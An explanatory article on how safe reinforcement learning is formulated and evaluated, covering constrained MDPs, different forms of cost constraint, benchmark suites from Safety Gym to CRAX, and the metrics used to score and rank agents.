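# How Safe Reinforcement Learning Is Evaluated, and What Its Benchmarks Can and Cannot Establish

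## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safe?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used this method to play Go, control robots and fine-tune language models. Safe reinforcement learning requires the agent not only to do its task well but also to keep some measure of harm low. Most of the evidence on whether agents do both comes from simulated tasks, where "safe" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech.

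### A robot, its reward and its cost

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. In roughly its simplest task, a small wheeled robot moves on a flat floor where one circle is the goal and several others are danger zones, called hazards. When the robot reaches the goal, a new goal appears somewhere else.

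At every time step, the robot reads its sensors and chooses a movement. The rule that turns readings into movements is its policy, written π, and is usually a neural network. Each step yields a reward, such as 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a fresh layout to a stopping point, here after 1,000 steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the return.

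Nothing in this setup keeps the robot out of the hazards. The straight line to the goal is the fastest route even when a hazard lies on it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots single episodes of a similar task. An agent trained on reward alone went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained to account for harm as well went round most of them and reached 31.

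To register the harm, the environment produces a second number, the cost: 1 for each step the robot spends inside a hazard, 0 for every other step. The standard way of putting reward and cost together is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (A Markov decision process is an environment in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action.) Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, T for the last step, and E for the average over random layouts and the policy's own random choices. Then

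J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T]

and the problem is to

**maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.**

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected cost per episode is at most d, a limit chosen by a person. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. Many papers also discount rewards and costs, multiplying those at step t by γ^t for some γ just below 1, so later harm counts less toward the limit. With γ = 0.99, a step inside a hazard at time 500 counts for less than 1% of the same step at the start.

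*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several other definitions of safety. Under one, a safe agent behaves as people want. Under another, it can always return to where it was, so every error is reversible. Ray and colleagues object to reversibility as a general rule because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, and they proposed constraints as the standard instead. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues described a limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted formulation in the field.

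### Why not just subtract the cost?

The alternative is to give the robot a single reward, r_t − w·c_t, with a fixed penalty weight w, and train it with any ordinary learning method. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which w gives the level of safety they want. No formula that one could check before training converts a requirement like "at most 25 hazard steps per episode" into a weight, so the designer has to guess w and test each guess with a training run. If w is too small, the robot ignores the hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may fail to learn anything.

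Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well guessing the weights works as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, many of the seven weights worked. With marker and lava together, two of 49 training runs produced an agent that met both requirements and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. A finer search might have found a combination that worked, but each added requirement multiplies the number of combinations to try.

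A penalty weight that works in one environment does not reliably work in another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that the same penalty weights led to drastically different behaviour on different simulated robots, often with very poor task performance. In the CRAX experiments, an agent that subtracted cost from reward stayed under the cost limit in seven of eight environments at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

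Sometimes no penalty weight singles out the best policy within a cost limit. Suppose the robot has only two ways to drive. Careful driving reaches 20 goals per episode with no hazard steps, while reckless driving reaches 30 goals with 250 hazard steps. If the limit is an average cost of 25 hazard steps per episode, the best policy drives recklessly in one episode out of ten, for an average return of 21. If each hazard step instead subtracts a penalty w from the reward, reckless driving gains 10 and loses 250w relative to careful driving, so it is better when w is below 0.04 and worse when w is above it. At exactly 0.04, both ways of driving and every mixture of them earn the same reward, so an agent maximizing that reward has no reason to settle on one reckless episode in ten.

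The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues more generally that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose actions at random, whereas a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not. Even the ideal weight therefore does not determine the right policy.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that, in deep learning generally, cost limits provide more accountability than penalty weights. People can check whether a cost limit is met, and raising it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

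*ROSARL* (2023), however, points out that a cost function can be as hard to get right as a reward function, so the effort might be better spent on one good reward. If the requirement is no harm at all, a penalty in the reward can be enough, at least in theory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models unsafe states as traps that the agent can never leave, with a reward of −C at every step, and derives how large C must be for the optimal policy always to choose safe actions. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also finds that a large enough penalty suffices, but its size depends on the dynamics of the system, and an arbitrarily large one may lead to poor exploration. These results apply to optimal policies, which training may not find, and to a requirement of no harm rather than a limit such as "at most 25". When some harm is allowed but must be limited, the argument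 for a separate cost looks strong.

### What exactly does the limit apply to?

The robot that drives recklessly in one episode out of ten satisfies the CMDP, yet it spends a quarter of that episode inside hazards. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the hazards represent. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what the battery holds. The total is the right quantity to constrain there, but constraining only its average gives little assurance, because a car with enough charge on average will still strand some of its drivers.

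Researchers therefore also use stricter constraints. Write C for the total cost of one episode.

- A **chance constraint** limits how often C may exceed the cost limit.
- **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average of C over the worst episodes, for instance the worst tenth, and the constraint keeps that average under the limit.
- A **limit at every state** applies to the expected cost of the policy's next action, wherever the robot happens to be.
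- **Almost-sure safety** requires C to stay within the limit with probability 1.

The table applies them to the one-in-ten robot and to a steadier robot that clips the edge of a hazard for 20 steps in every episode.

| Constraint | One-in-ten robot (cost 0, 0, … 250) | Steady robot (cost 20 every time) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost: E[C] ≤ 25 | 25: passes | 20: passes |
| Chance: P(C > 25) ≤ 5% | 10%: fails | 0%: passes |
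| CVaR: mean of worst tenth ≤ 25 | 250: fails | 20: passes |
| Every state: expected cost of next action ≤ 0.1 | 1 inside a hazard: fails | 1 inside a hazard: fails |
| Almost sure: P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | 90%: fails | 100%: passes |

The chance constraint limits how often bad episodes occur, but not how bad they are. If the reckless episodes had a cost of 900 instead of 250, the 10% in the table would stay the same, while CVaR would rise to 900. Almost-sure safety requires the cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, and *Saute RL* (2022) describes it as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR. It still allows the steady robot to drive through a hazard in every episode, because the robot's cost of 20 is below the limit of 25. That may be fine if the hazard is a patch of rough ground, but not if it is a person.

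In such cases, it is more natural to ask whether the robot ever enters a hazard, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose at most 10% of episodes may include any entry. The one-in-ten robot now passes, and the steady robot fails because it enters a hazard in every episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that limiting the probability of harm is not equivalent to limiting expected cost.

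A limit on expected cost can still guarantee a limit on the probability of entering a hazard. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of ever entering a hazard is at most the expected number of steps inside one. A cost limit of 0.1 therefore keeps the probability of entry to at most 10%. But that limit is far stricter than necessary for the one-in-ten robot, which meets the 10% rule with an expected cost of 25, which is 250 times that limit.

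Wachi and colleagues also describe a limit on the expected cost at each time step, averaged over episodes. This sounds much like the limit at every state but can give a different result. If the one-in-ten robot's hazard steps are spread evenly across the episode, its expected cost at any step is only 0.025, so it would pass a limit of 0.1 on this measure but fail the every-state version. Stricter forms usually bring more safety and less reward, and Wachi and colleagues treat the choice as dependent on the application.

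### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards?

All of this concerns a single policy, but training produces a long series of them, and the early ones perform badly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a product in a factory. If it learns by trial and error, it may damage itself or hurt someone nearby long before it becomes competent. Avoiding harm during learning as well as after it is called safe exploration.

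A final policy can look safe even if the training run that produced it was very unsafe. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost from training divided by the number of training steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode was within the limit. Suppose the final policy has a cost of 20 per episode but training episodes averaged 80. The final policy is within the limit, but the cost rate is 0.08, well above 0.025. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can't distinguish wild swings between safe and unsafe behaviour from steady behaviour with the same average cost.

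Safety during training is hard to guarantee. According to Wachi and colleagues, methods that limit total cost are usually designed to be safe once learning has converged, while those that guarantee safety throughout training mostly use limits on each step. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound for every update of their total-cost method, but it allows cost to exceed the limit by some amount. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a step-size setting of 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times a term that measures how far the new policy's choices can shift expected cost from any one state. Mestres and colleagues proved a high-probability bound on violations throughout training for a policy that starts out safe, though they say their robot experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

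Safety during training matters less in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that learning would shift towards the real world as simulators reached their limits. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues still trained in simulation, then moved the finished policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further learning. Agents can also learn from recorded data, which avoids the risk because they do no exploring of their own.

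### The algorithms and the tests

Three general-purpose learning algorithms come up constantly in this literature. None of them has any notion of cost until someone adds one.

- **TRPO** (trust region policy optimization) improves the policy in steps, and limits how far each new policy may move from the last.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) pursues the same restraint more simply, by clipping the training objective so that large changes to the policy bring no extra gain.
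- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience from earlier policies and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task.

To compare methods built on these, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with agreed ways of scoring. A safety benchmark does not necessarily define what counts as safe. Safety Gym supplies a cost at every step, but the user chooses the form of constraint and the cost limit. CRAX can accommodate other forms of constraint, but Tomilin and colleagues evaluated safety only by expected total cost, and the one-in-ten robot would pass that test.

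## What tasks are agents tested on?

Most later suites of safety tasks follow the design of Safety Gym. In Safety Gym, a researcher picks a robot, a task and a level of difficulty, and the software supplies the layout, the reward and the cost.

### Inside a Safety Gym episode

Point, the simplest of the three robots, moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it must coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must learn to walk before it can do anything else. Ray and colleagues designed it so that random movements should keep it upright and carry it some distance, which gives learning a starting point.

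There are also three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked circle. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it pushes a box into a marked circle. Each time the robot succeeds, the environment picks a new circle or lights another button, and the episode continues. The robot receives a reward for reaching the goal and a small bonus for progress, such as getting closer to it.

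Five kinds of object can produce a cost:

- Hazards are the danger zones already described, which the robot can drive straight through.
- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile things, and the robot should not touch or move them.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles fixed in place.
- Buttons produce a cost when the robot presses one that is not lit.
- Gremlins are moving objects, and the robot has to keep out of their way.

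In level 1 of the Button task, for example, the environment scatters buttons, hazards and gremlins at random and lights one button. At every step, the Point robot's policy receives the sensor readings and returns two numbers between −1 and 1, one for each control. If the robot touches a gremlin for three steps on its way to the lit button, it incurs a cost of 1 at each of those steps. The cost is still 1 if the robot is also inside a hazard, because the benchmark only registers whether anything unsafe happened at that step. Nothing is damaged, and the robot carries on until step 1,000. In the videos accompanying OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), a red warning light flashes around the robot whenever it incurs a cost.

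The robot senses its surroundings mainly through a simplified form of lidar. Real lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Safety Gym's default version, pseudo-lidar, instead calculates a ring of readings around the robot from the positions of all the objects of one kind. Hazards and gremlins have separate rings, so the agent never has to work out from an object's shape whether it is dangerous. A real robot would have a harder task, because it would have to recognise a vase before it could avoid one. The simulated robot also has motion sensors, such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope.

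Combining three robots, three tasks and three levels gives 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain nothing dangerous, and researchers use them to check that an agent can do the task at all. The other 18 have constraints, with many more dangerous objects at level 2 than at level 1. The constraints don't cover every object that looks fragile. For example, the Goal task at level 1 includes one vase that the robot can hit without violating a constraint.

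Every episode has a new layout, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or about 10,000 layouts, and Doggo for ten times as long. They did not set aside layouts for testing, although their software allows it.

### Safety-Gymnasium and the speed limit

Safety Gym soon became awkward to use because it depended on mujoco-py, a software package that received no updates after 2021 and needed particular versions of a compiler. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on current software that users can install with one command. It kept the three robots and three tasks and added much more.

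The new speed-limit tasks have no dangerous objects at all. A simulated body, such as the four-legged Ant, earns reward for running forwards. With v_x and v_y for its velocity in the two directions of the plane, the cost at each step is

**c = 1 if √(v_x² + v_y²) > v_limit, and 0 otherwise.**

For the Ant, v_limit is 2.62 metres per second. A robot avoiding hazards can often lower its cost by finding a better route, but a robot with a speed limit has to give up some of the speed that earns its reward. Ji and colleagues trained an Ant with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and its cost averaged 944 per episode, so it was over the limit nearly all the time.

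In another new task, Circle, the robot earns reward for travelling around a circle, but walls cut off part of it. Crossing a wall produces a cost, so the best safe route follows the wall for part of the way.

Other additions change the robot or its sensors. Racecar steers and accelerates more like a real car. In the multi-agent tasks, several policies control one body, and each has its own costs. For example, one policy may move the Ant's front legs while another moves its back legs. The vision tasks replace sensor readings with camera images of a construction site or a racetrack. In another task, one robot hand has to throw a ball to a second hand. The cost is 1 whenever a joint at the base of the forefinger bends sideways by more than 10 degrees, although the joint can reach 20.

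Ji and colleagues criticise Safety Gym for reducing every cost to 0 or 1. An agent receives the same cost for knocking a vase hard as for nudging it, and the same cost for two simultaneous violations as for one. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own speed limit, since an agent receives the same cost for running 1% too fast as for running at twice the limit.

In the CRAX paper, Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control, where actions are quantities like force rather than choices from a list. Convenience probably explains much of its popularity, since the suite kept familiar tasks, worked on current software, and came with a library of 16 algorithms to compare against.

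### Control and driving

Several other suites appeared around the same time. Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) also has navigation tasks in a 3D physics simulator. GUARD (2023) includes a wide range of robots, tasks and constraints, along with implementations of the main safe learning algorithms.

Safe-control-gym (2022) is closer to traditional control engineering. Its tasks include balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a small four-rotor drone along a set path. Researchers set limits on the system's state or control signals and can then disturb the system. According to Ji and colleagues, the disturbances can affect a robot's inputs, state or inertial properties, such as its mass. A controller that works only at the drone's expected mass would do badly when that mass is changed.

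MetaDrive (2022) is a driving simulator that assembles roads from standard pieces and fills them with traffic. The agent has to drive to a destination. In the safety tasks, a crash adds a cost of 1 and the car drives on, much as the Safety Gym robot continues after hitting a vase.

### Seeing the danger

Most of these suites give the agent a list of measurements. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which uses the engine of the video game Doom, gives it a first-person colour image of 160 by 120 pixels. The image shows only the 90 degrees in front of the agent. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or one minute of game time.

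HASARD has six scenarios, each with its own source of cost:

- collecting weapons without exceeding a carrying capacity
- gathering health items without picking up poison
- firing rockets at moving targets without hitting neutral characters nearby
- jumping between platforms to collect items without landing in lava
- climbing down a cave without taking damage from long falls
- blowing up barrels without harming bystanders or oneself

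Several of these tasks require prediction. A rocket takes time to arrive, so the agent has to judge where the target and the bystanders will be when it does. The cost is often higher for worse outcomes, such as a longer fall or more bystanders harmed. Overloading adds to the cost and also slows the agent down, which makes the rest of the task harder.

The three levels introduce new problems rather than just more objects. In the weapons scenario, level 1 shows the whole map, level 2 adds obstacles that block the view, and level 3 adds worthless items that use up carrying capacity and acid pits that a heavily loaded agent may not be able to jump over. Tomilin and colleagues designed every scenario so that the agent can always avoid cost. They also provide versions in which any violation has immediate consequences, for uses that allow no margin of error.

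Part of the difficulty is telling objects apart by sight. In the weapons scenario, agents earned 21% more reward at a similar cost when the images were recoloured to give each type of object its own fixed colour. Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar already distinguishes objects by type for its agents.

### Power stations and supply chains

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) has nine environments without robots, all drawn from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling. The tasks include running a power grid, blending fuels, managing stock in a supply chain and planning compressor maintenance.

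In one environment, the agent runs five power generators for 24 hours. Every hour it decides which generators should be on and how much power each should produce. It therefore has to combine yes-or-no decisions with continuous ones, which Safety Gym's robots never have to do. The reward is the negative of the operating expense. The agent incurs a cost when it breaks an engineering rule, for example by switching a generator off before it has run for its minimum time, changing its output too fast or overloading a transmission line.

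When the agent chooses a forbidden action here, the environment often replaces it with a permitted one and adds a penalty. The cost then partly measures attempted violations, whereas the Safety Gym robot actually drives into the hazard.

It is not always obvious whether a failure should lower the reward or add to the cost. Failing to supply enough electricity lowers the reward in the generator environment but adds to the cost in another of the nine, where the agent plans which generators to build over many years. Both choices are defensible, but an agent that leaves people without power could stay within the cost limit in the first environment and exceed it in the second.

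Unlike the robot suites, SafeOR-Gym also lets researchers measure how far an agent falls short of the best safe solution, instead of only comparing it with other agents. This is possible because most of its environments involve no chance, so conventional optimisation software can calculate the highest reward achievable without violating any constraint.

### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in June 2026, mainly to make experiments faster. Safety-Gymnasium runs most of its simulations on ordinary processors, while CRAX runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor, which can handle thousands of copies of an environment at once. On three tasks run on identical hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps a second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on one task and about 1 million on the other two. Tomilin and colleagues ran their whole evaluation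 in two weeks on a single graphics processor, and estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks. The robots below are the ones in the main experiments, though several tasks also accept others.

| Task | Robot | What produces the cost | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Hitting obstacles or entering hazard zones | 12, 16, 20 hazards |
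| Push | Point | The same, for the robot but not the block | Goal stands still, moves, moves faster |
| Circle | Point | Leaving the arena or entering a hazard | Smaller arena; 0, 1, 2 hazards |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | 100%, 75%, 50% of an unconstrained agent's speed |
| Height | Humanoid | Rising too high, as under a low ceiling | 1.30, 1.15, 1.00 metres |
| Lift | Six-legged Spider | Putting restricted feet on the floor | 2, 3, 4 restricted feet |
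| Pathway | Two-legged Walker | Stepping in hazard zones or falling | Gaps of up to 6, 4, 2 metres between hazards |
| Reach | Two-part arm | Any part of the arm overlapping a hazard | 4, 7, 10 hazards |

Tomilin and colleagues sort the costs into five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact with the floor, and boundaries. Some costs are still 0 or 1 but others are graded. For a round hazard zone of radius r in the Goal task, a robot at distance x from the centre incurs a cost of

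**c = k · max(0, 1 − x/r),**

where k is a fixed weight. The cost is zero at the edge, k/2 halfway in and k at the centre. Pathway squares the term in brackets for each foot, so a foot halfway in incurs only a quarter of the maximum. Clipping an edge is therefore much cheaper than landing in the middle, which answers the complaint that Ji and colleagues made about Safety Gym.

By default, agents receive measurements of their own bodies and, in the navigation tasks, lidar and compass readings. Researchers can instead use 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera either on the robot or outside it. When learning from images, no agent learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without safety constraints.

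At level 1 of Height and Pathway, even an agent trained on reward alone ended up within the cost limit, so a safe score there is weak evidence of how well a method handles constraints. The harder levels are more informative.

Several CRAX tasks share names with tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, but their scores are generally not comparable. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made Goal and Push harder, with more hazards inside a walled arena. Velocity scores are the exception, because a standard body and a single speed limit define the task almost completely.

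### The suites side by side

| Suite | Domain | Source of cost | Form of constraint | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Robot navigation | Touching or entering dangerous objects | User's choice; expected total cost in the original tests | Lidar and motion sensors |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Navigation, running, robot hands | As above, plus speed, walls and joint angles | Expected total cost | Sensors or camera |
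| Safe-control-gym | Cart-pole and drone control | Breaking limits on state or control signals | Limits set by the user | State measurements |
| MetaDrive | Driving | Crashes | User's choice | Lidar or camera |
| HASARD | First-person video game | Falls, lava, poison, overloading, harm to bystanders | Expected total cost; strict versions available | Camera |
| SafeOR-Gym | Industrial planning | Breaking operating rules | Expected total cost | Stock levels, equipment status, forecasts |
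| CRAX | Navigation, walking, reaching | Hazards, speed, height, floor contact, boundaries | Expected total cost; others possible | Sensors or camera |

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, SafeOR-Gym and CRAX all tested agents with a cost limit of 25, but each measures cost differently. In Safety Gym, the limit allows 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. In CRAX's Height task, cost depends on how far the robot rises above the permitted height and for how long. In SafeOR-Gym's generator environment, cost is the total of engineering penalties over a day of hourly decisions. An agent with a cost of 20 in one suite is therefore not necessarily safer than an agent with a cost of 30 in another.

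### Learning from recorded data

An agent in any of these suites normally learns by acting, but in offline safe reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset that other policies or people have already produced. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward and cost that followed, and the next situation. The agent uses these entries to try to work out a policy that earns a high return within the cost limit. This suits areas such as driving, where records are plentiful and experiments are dangerous. However, the agent cannot check its guesses. If every robot in the dataset stayed well away from hazards, the data contain nothing about what happens inside one, and the agent may wrongly estimate that a shortcut through a hazard incurs little cost. The result therefore depends heavily on which behaviour the dataset includes. Researchers have recorded such datasets on Safety-Gymnasium,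 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and they usually run the finished policy in the same simulator to measure its return and cost.

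## How is behaviour turned into a safety score?

A test of 100 episodes, each lasting 1,000 steps, yields 100,000 rewards and 100,000 costs. Researchers reduce these to a few numbers before comparing agents, and agents that behave very differently can get the same numbers. Most later benchmarks report some of the measures Ray and colleagues chose for Safety Gym.

### The Safety Gym protocol

The protocol tracks average return (J_r), average episode cost (J_c) and the cost rate (ρ_c) throughout training. The final return and episode cost describe the finished policy, while the cost rate covers all of training.

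Ray and colleagues expected some disagreement about the cost rate and defended it against the alternatives. The simplest alternative is the total cost over training, but totals are hard to compare when runs differ in length. A run of 10 million steps with a total cost of 400,000 has a cost rate of 0.04 per step. A run of 20 million steps with a total cost of 600,000 has a higher total but a lower rate, 0.03 per step.

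Another option is to count only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues reject this because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. A robot that spends 24 steps of every episode inside hazards does more harm than one that spends none, even if the limit is 25. They also want the measure to include everything the agent did in training, not only its behaviour in separate tests. Agents often act more randomly during training than in tests, so tests alone could miss much of the harm.

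The cost rate hides instability, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. A run whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate, 0.025, as a run whose episodes all cost 25. They also warn that a very long run can dilute high early costs. Suppose an agent's episodes cost 100 each for the first 10 million steps and 10 each from then on. After 10 million steps, its cost rate is 0.1, four times what a limit of 25 allows. After 100 million steps, the rate is 0.019, which is within the limit, although the early harm is unchanged.

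### Ranking two agents

Under the first ranking rule, any agent whose average cost exceeds the limit ranks below every agent within it, whatever their returns. Ray and colleagues reason that a safety requirement is usually satisfied at some point, and that reducing cost further brings no meaningful gain in safety. An agent that slightly exceeds the limit, with a return of 30 and a cost of 26, therefore ranks below one that never moves and has a return and cost of 0. Ray and colleagues offer this as a common rule rather than a universal one.

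For two agents that are both within the limit and have trained for the same number of steps, they use dominance. Agent 1 dominates agent 2 if

**J_r(1) ≥ J_r(2) and ρ_c(1) ≤ ρ_c(2), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.**

Agent 1 dominates agent 2 if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Often neither agent dominates. If one has a return of 20 and a cost rate of 0.020 and the other has 15 and 0.010, someone has to decide whether the extra return justifies the higher cost rate. Final costs of 5 and 24 count as equally good if both are within the limit.

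Tomilin and colleagues use a simpler scheme in CRAX, where a method wins an environment if it earns the highest reward of all the methods below the limit. There is always a winner if at least one method is below the limit, but the winner may have no way of handling constraints. Ordinary PPO, which has none, won one environment at each of the two easier levels.

### Averaging over many environments

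A return of 10 may be excellent in one environment and poor in another, so returns need a common scale before anyone can average them. Ray and colleagues use the results of ordinary PPO in the same environment as the yardstick. Marking PPO's results with a star, the normalised scores are

return: **J_r / J_r***

violation: **max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c* − d)**

cost rate: **ρ_c / ρ_c***

where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO reaches a return of 25 with an episode cost of 125 and a cost rate of 0.1, and a safer agent reaches 10, 35 and 0.05. With d = 25, the safer agent has a normalised return of 0.4, a violation of 10/100 = 0.1 and a normalised cost rate of 0.5. It earns 40% of what PPO earns and exceeds the limit by a tenth as much.

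These scores are averaged over environments and seeds. The violation is never negative, so staying well under the limit in one environment cannot offset exceeding it in another. An acceptable method should have an average violation of zero, or close enough for noise to explain the difference.

The scale depends on the PPO runs used as its reference. A better-tuned PPO with a higher return would lower every other method's normalised return, even if their behaviour stayed the same. The violation formula also fails when PPO itself stays within the limit, as it did on CRAX's Height and Pathway tasks at level 1. The denominator would then be ε, so a method that exceeded the limit by one unit of cost would score one million.

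### Three agents and one limit

Suppose the limit is 25 and three agents each complete 100 test episodes. Agent A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Agent B has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in the other 10, so its mean is (90 × 0 + 10 × 200) / 100 = 20. Agent C has a cost of 30 in every episode. The table also shows the violation rate (the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit) and the share whose cost exceeds four times the limit.

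| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Result at d = 25 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Violation rate (cost above 25) | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Episodes above 4d (cost above 100) | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Mean cost does not distinguish A from B, and it ranks C last regardless of return. But only B has any very bad episodes. The violation rate separates A from B but makes C look ten times as bad as B, because exceeding the limit by 5 counts the same as exceeding it by 175. The last row picks out only B, but its threshold of four times the limit is arbitrary. With a threshold of ten times the limit, no episode would count.

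As with the one-in-ten robot, the right measure depends on what the cost represents. The order of the arithmetic can also change the ranking. The Safety Gym formula averages cost over episodes and then subtracts the limit, which gives an excess of 0 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. Calculating the excess in each episode and then averaging gives 0, 17.5 and 5, which makes B the worst instead of C.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) also reports the CVaR of the finished policy's cost, here the average over the worst half of episodes. A scores 20, B 40 and C 30. Over the worst tenth, B would score 200 and the other two would stay the same, so a CVaR figure means little without the share of episodes it covers. In one of the paper's tests, with a limit of 5, Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) passed with a mean cost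 of 4.94, although the worst half of its episodes averaged 6.35.

### Long violations and brief ones

None of these measures shows how cost is spread within an episode. Agent A's 20 unsafe steps could be 20 brief contacts or one long stay inside a hazard. Eckel and colleagues illustrate this with two paths around a forbidden circle. The paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken stay inside the circle is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. They argue that a long violation is usually more harmful than several short ones, and that the agent learns less from it, because agents learn where the boundary is by crossing it.

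Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. They calculate it during training, as follows:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. In each batch of episodes collected between policy updates, keep only the largest of these fractions.
3. Average the results over all batches in the first, middle or last third of training. A stricter version averages only the worst batches, for instance the worst tenth.

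If a batch has three episodes of 1,000 steps, with longest unsafe runs of 8, 40 and 3 steps, its value is 0.04.

Methods with the same cost rate can have different EMCC scores. In the hardest version of a small test environment that Eckel and colleagues built, CPO and a SAC-based method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted about half an episode. After training, though, WCSAC's policy had a cost of 0.01, while CPO's had a cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5.

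Dividing total cost by episode length helps when episodes can end early. If a hopping robot falls over after 20 steps, its total cost stays under a limit of 25 even if every step was unsafe and cost the maximum of 1. But its EMCC in that case would be 1.

A low EMCC does not prove safety, however. In three versions of the same test environment, one method headed straight through the forbidden circle to the reward at its centre. The direct route kept its unsafe runs short, and the method had the lowest EMCC late in training even though its final cost was about 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. Differences in batch size also make it harder to compare EMCC across algorithms. CPO collected at least ten episodes per batch and the SAC-based methods collected one, and the worst of ten episodes tends to be worse than a single episode. CPO still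 had a lower EMCC than WCSAC, but where a method with large batches has the higher EMCC, the batch size may be part of the reason.

### Harm and progress during training

Tomilin and colleagues added two measures to CRAX because methods with similar final scores can take very different routes to them. Let C(t) be the average episode cost of the policy when tested after t training steps, with training running from T_0 to T_1. Then

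**cumulative violation = 1 / (d (T_1 − T_0)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt.**

This is the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. A value of 0 means no tested policy ever exceeded the limit. The measure addresses the weakness Ray and colleagues conceded. With a limit of 25, the run that alternates between 0 and 50 has an average excess of 12.5 and scores 0.5, while the steady run at 25 scores 0.

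However, cumulative violation ignores all cost below the limit, which Ray and colleagues objected to. A run that stays at 24 throughout scores the same as one that stays at 0. An agent that behaved like B at every stage of training would also have a cumulative violation of zero, because C(t) is already an average over episodes.

The companion measure looks at reward. Let R(t) be the average return of the policy when tested after t steps, and R* the best final return that any of the compared methods reached on the task. Then

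**reward efficiency = 1 / (R* (T_1 − T_0)) × ∫ R(t) dt.**

Suppose R* is 40. A method whose return climbs steadily from 0 to 40 averages 20 and has an efficiency of 0.5. A method that climbs steadily to 30 in the first tenth of training and stays there has an efficiency of 0.71, despite its lower final return. Tomilin and colleagues leave ordinary PPO out when they determine R*. Where staying safe greatly reduces return, PPO's return would be so high that every constrained method would score near zero, making them hard to tell apart. The same objection applies to normalising by PPO in Safety Gym. However, the score Tomilin and colleagues use is relative, so adding a stronger method to the comparison lowers the scores of the others.

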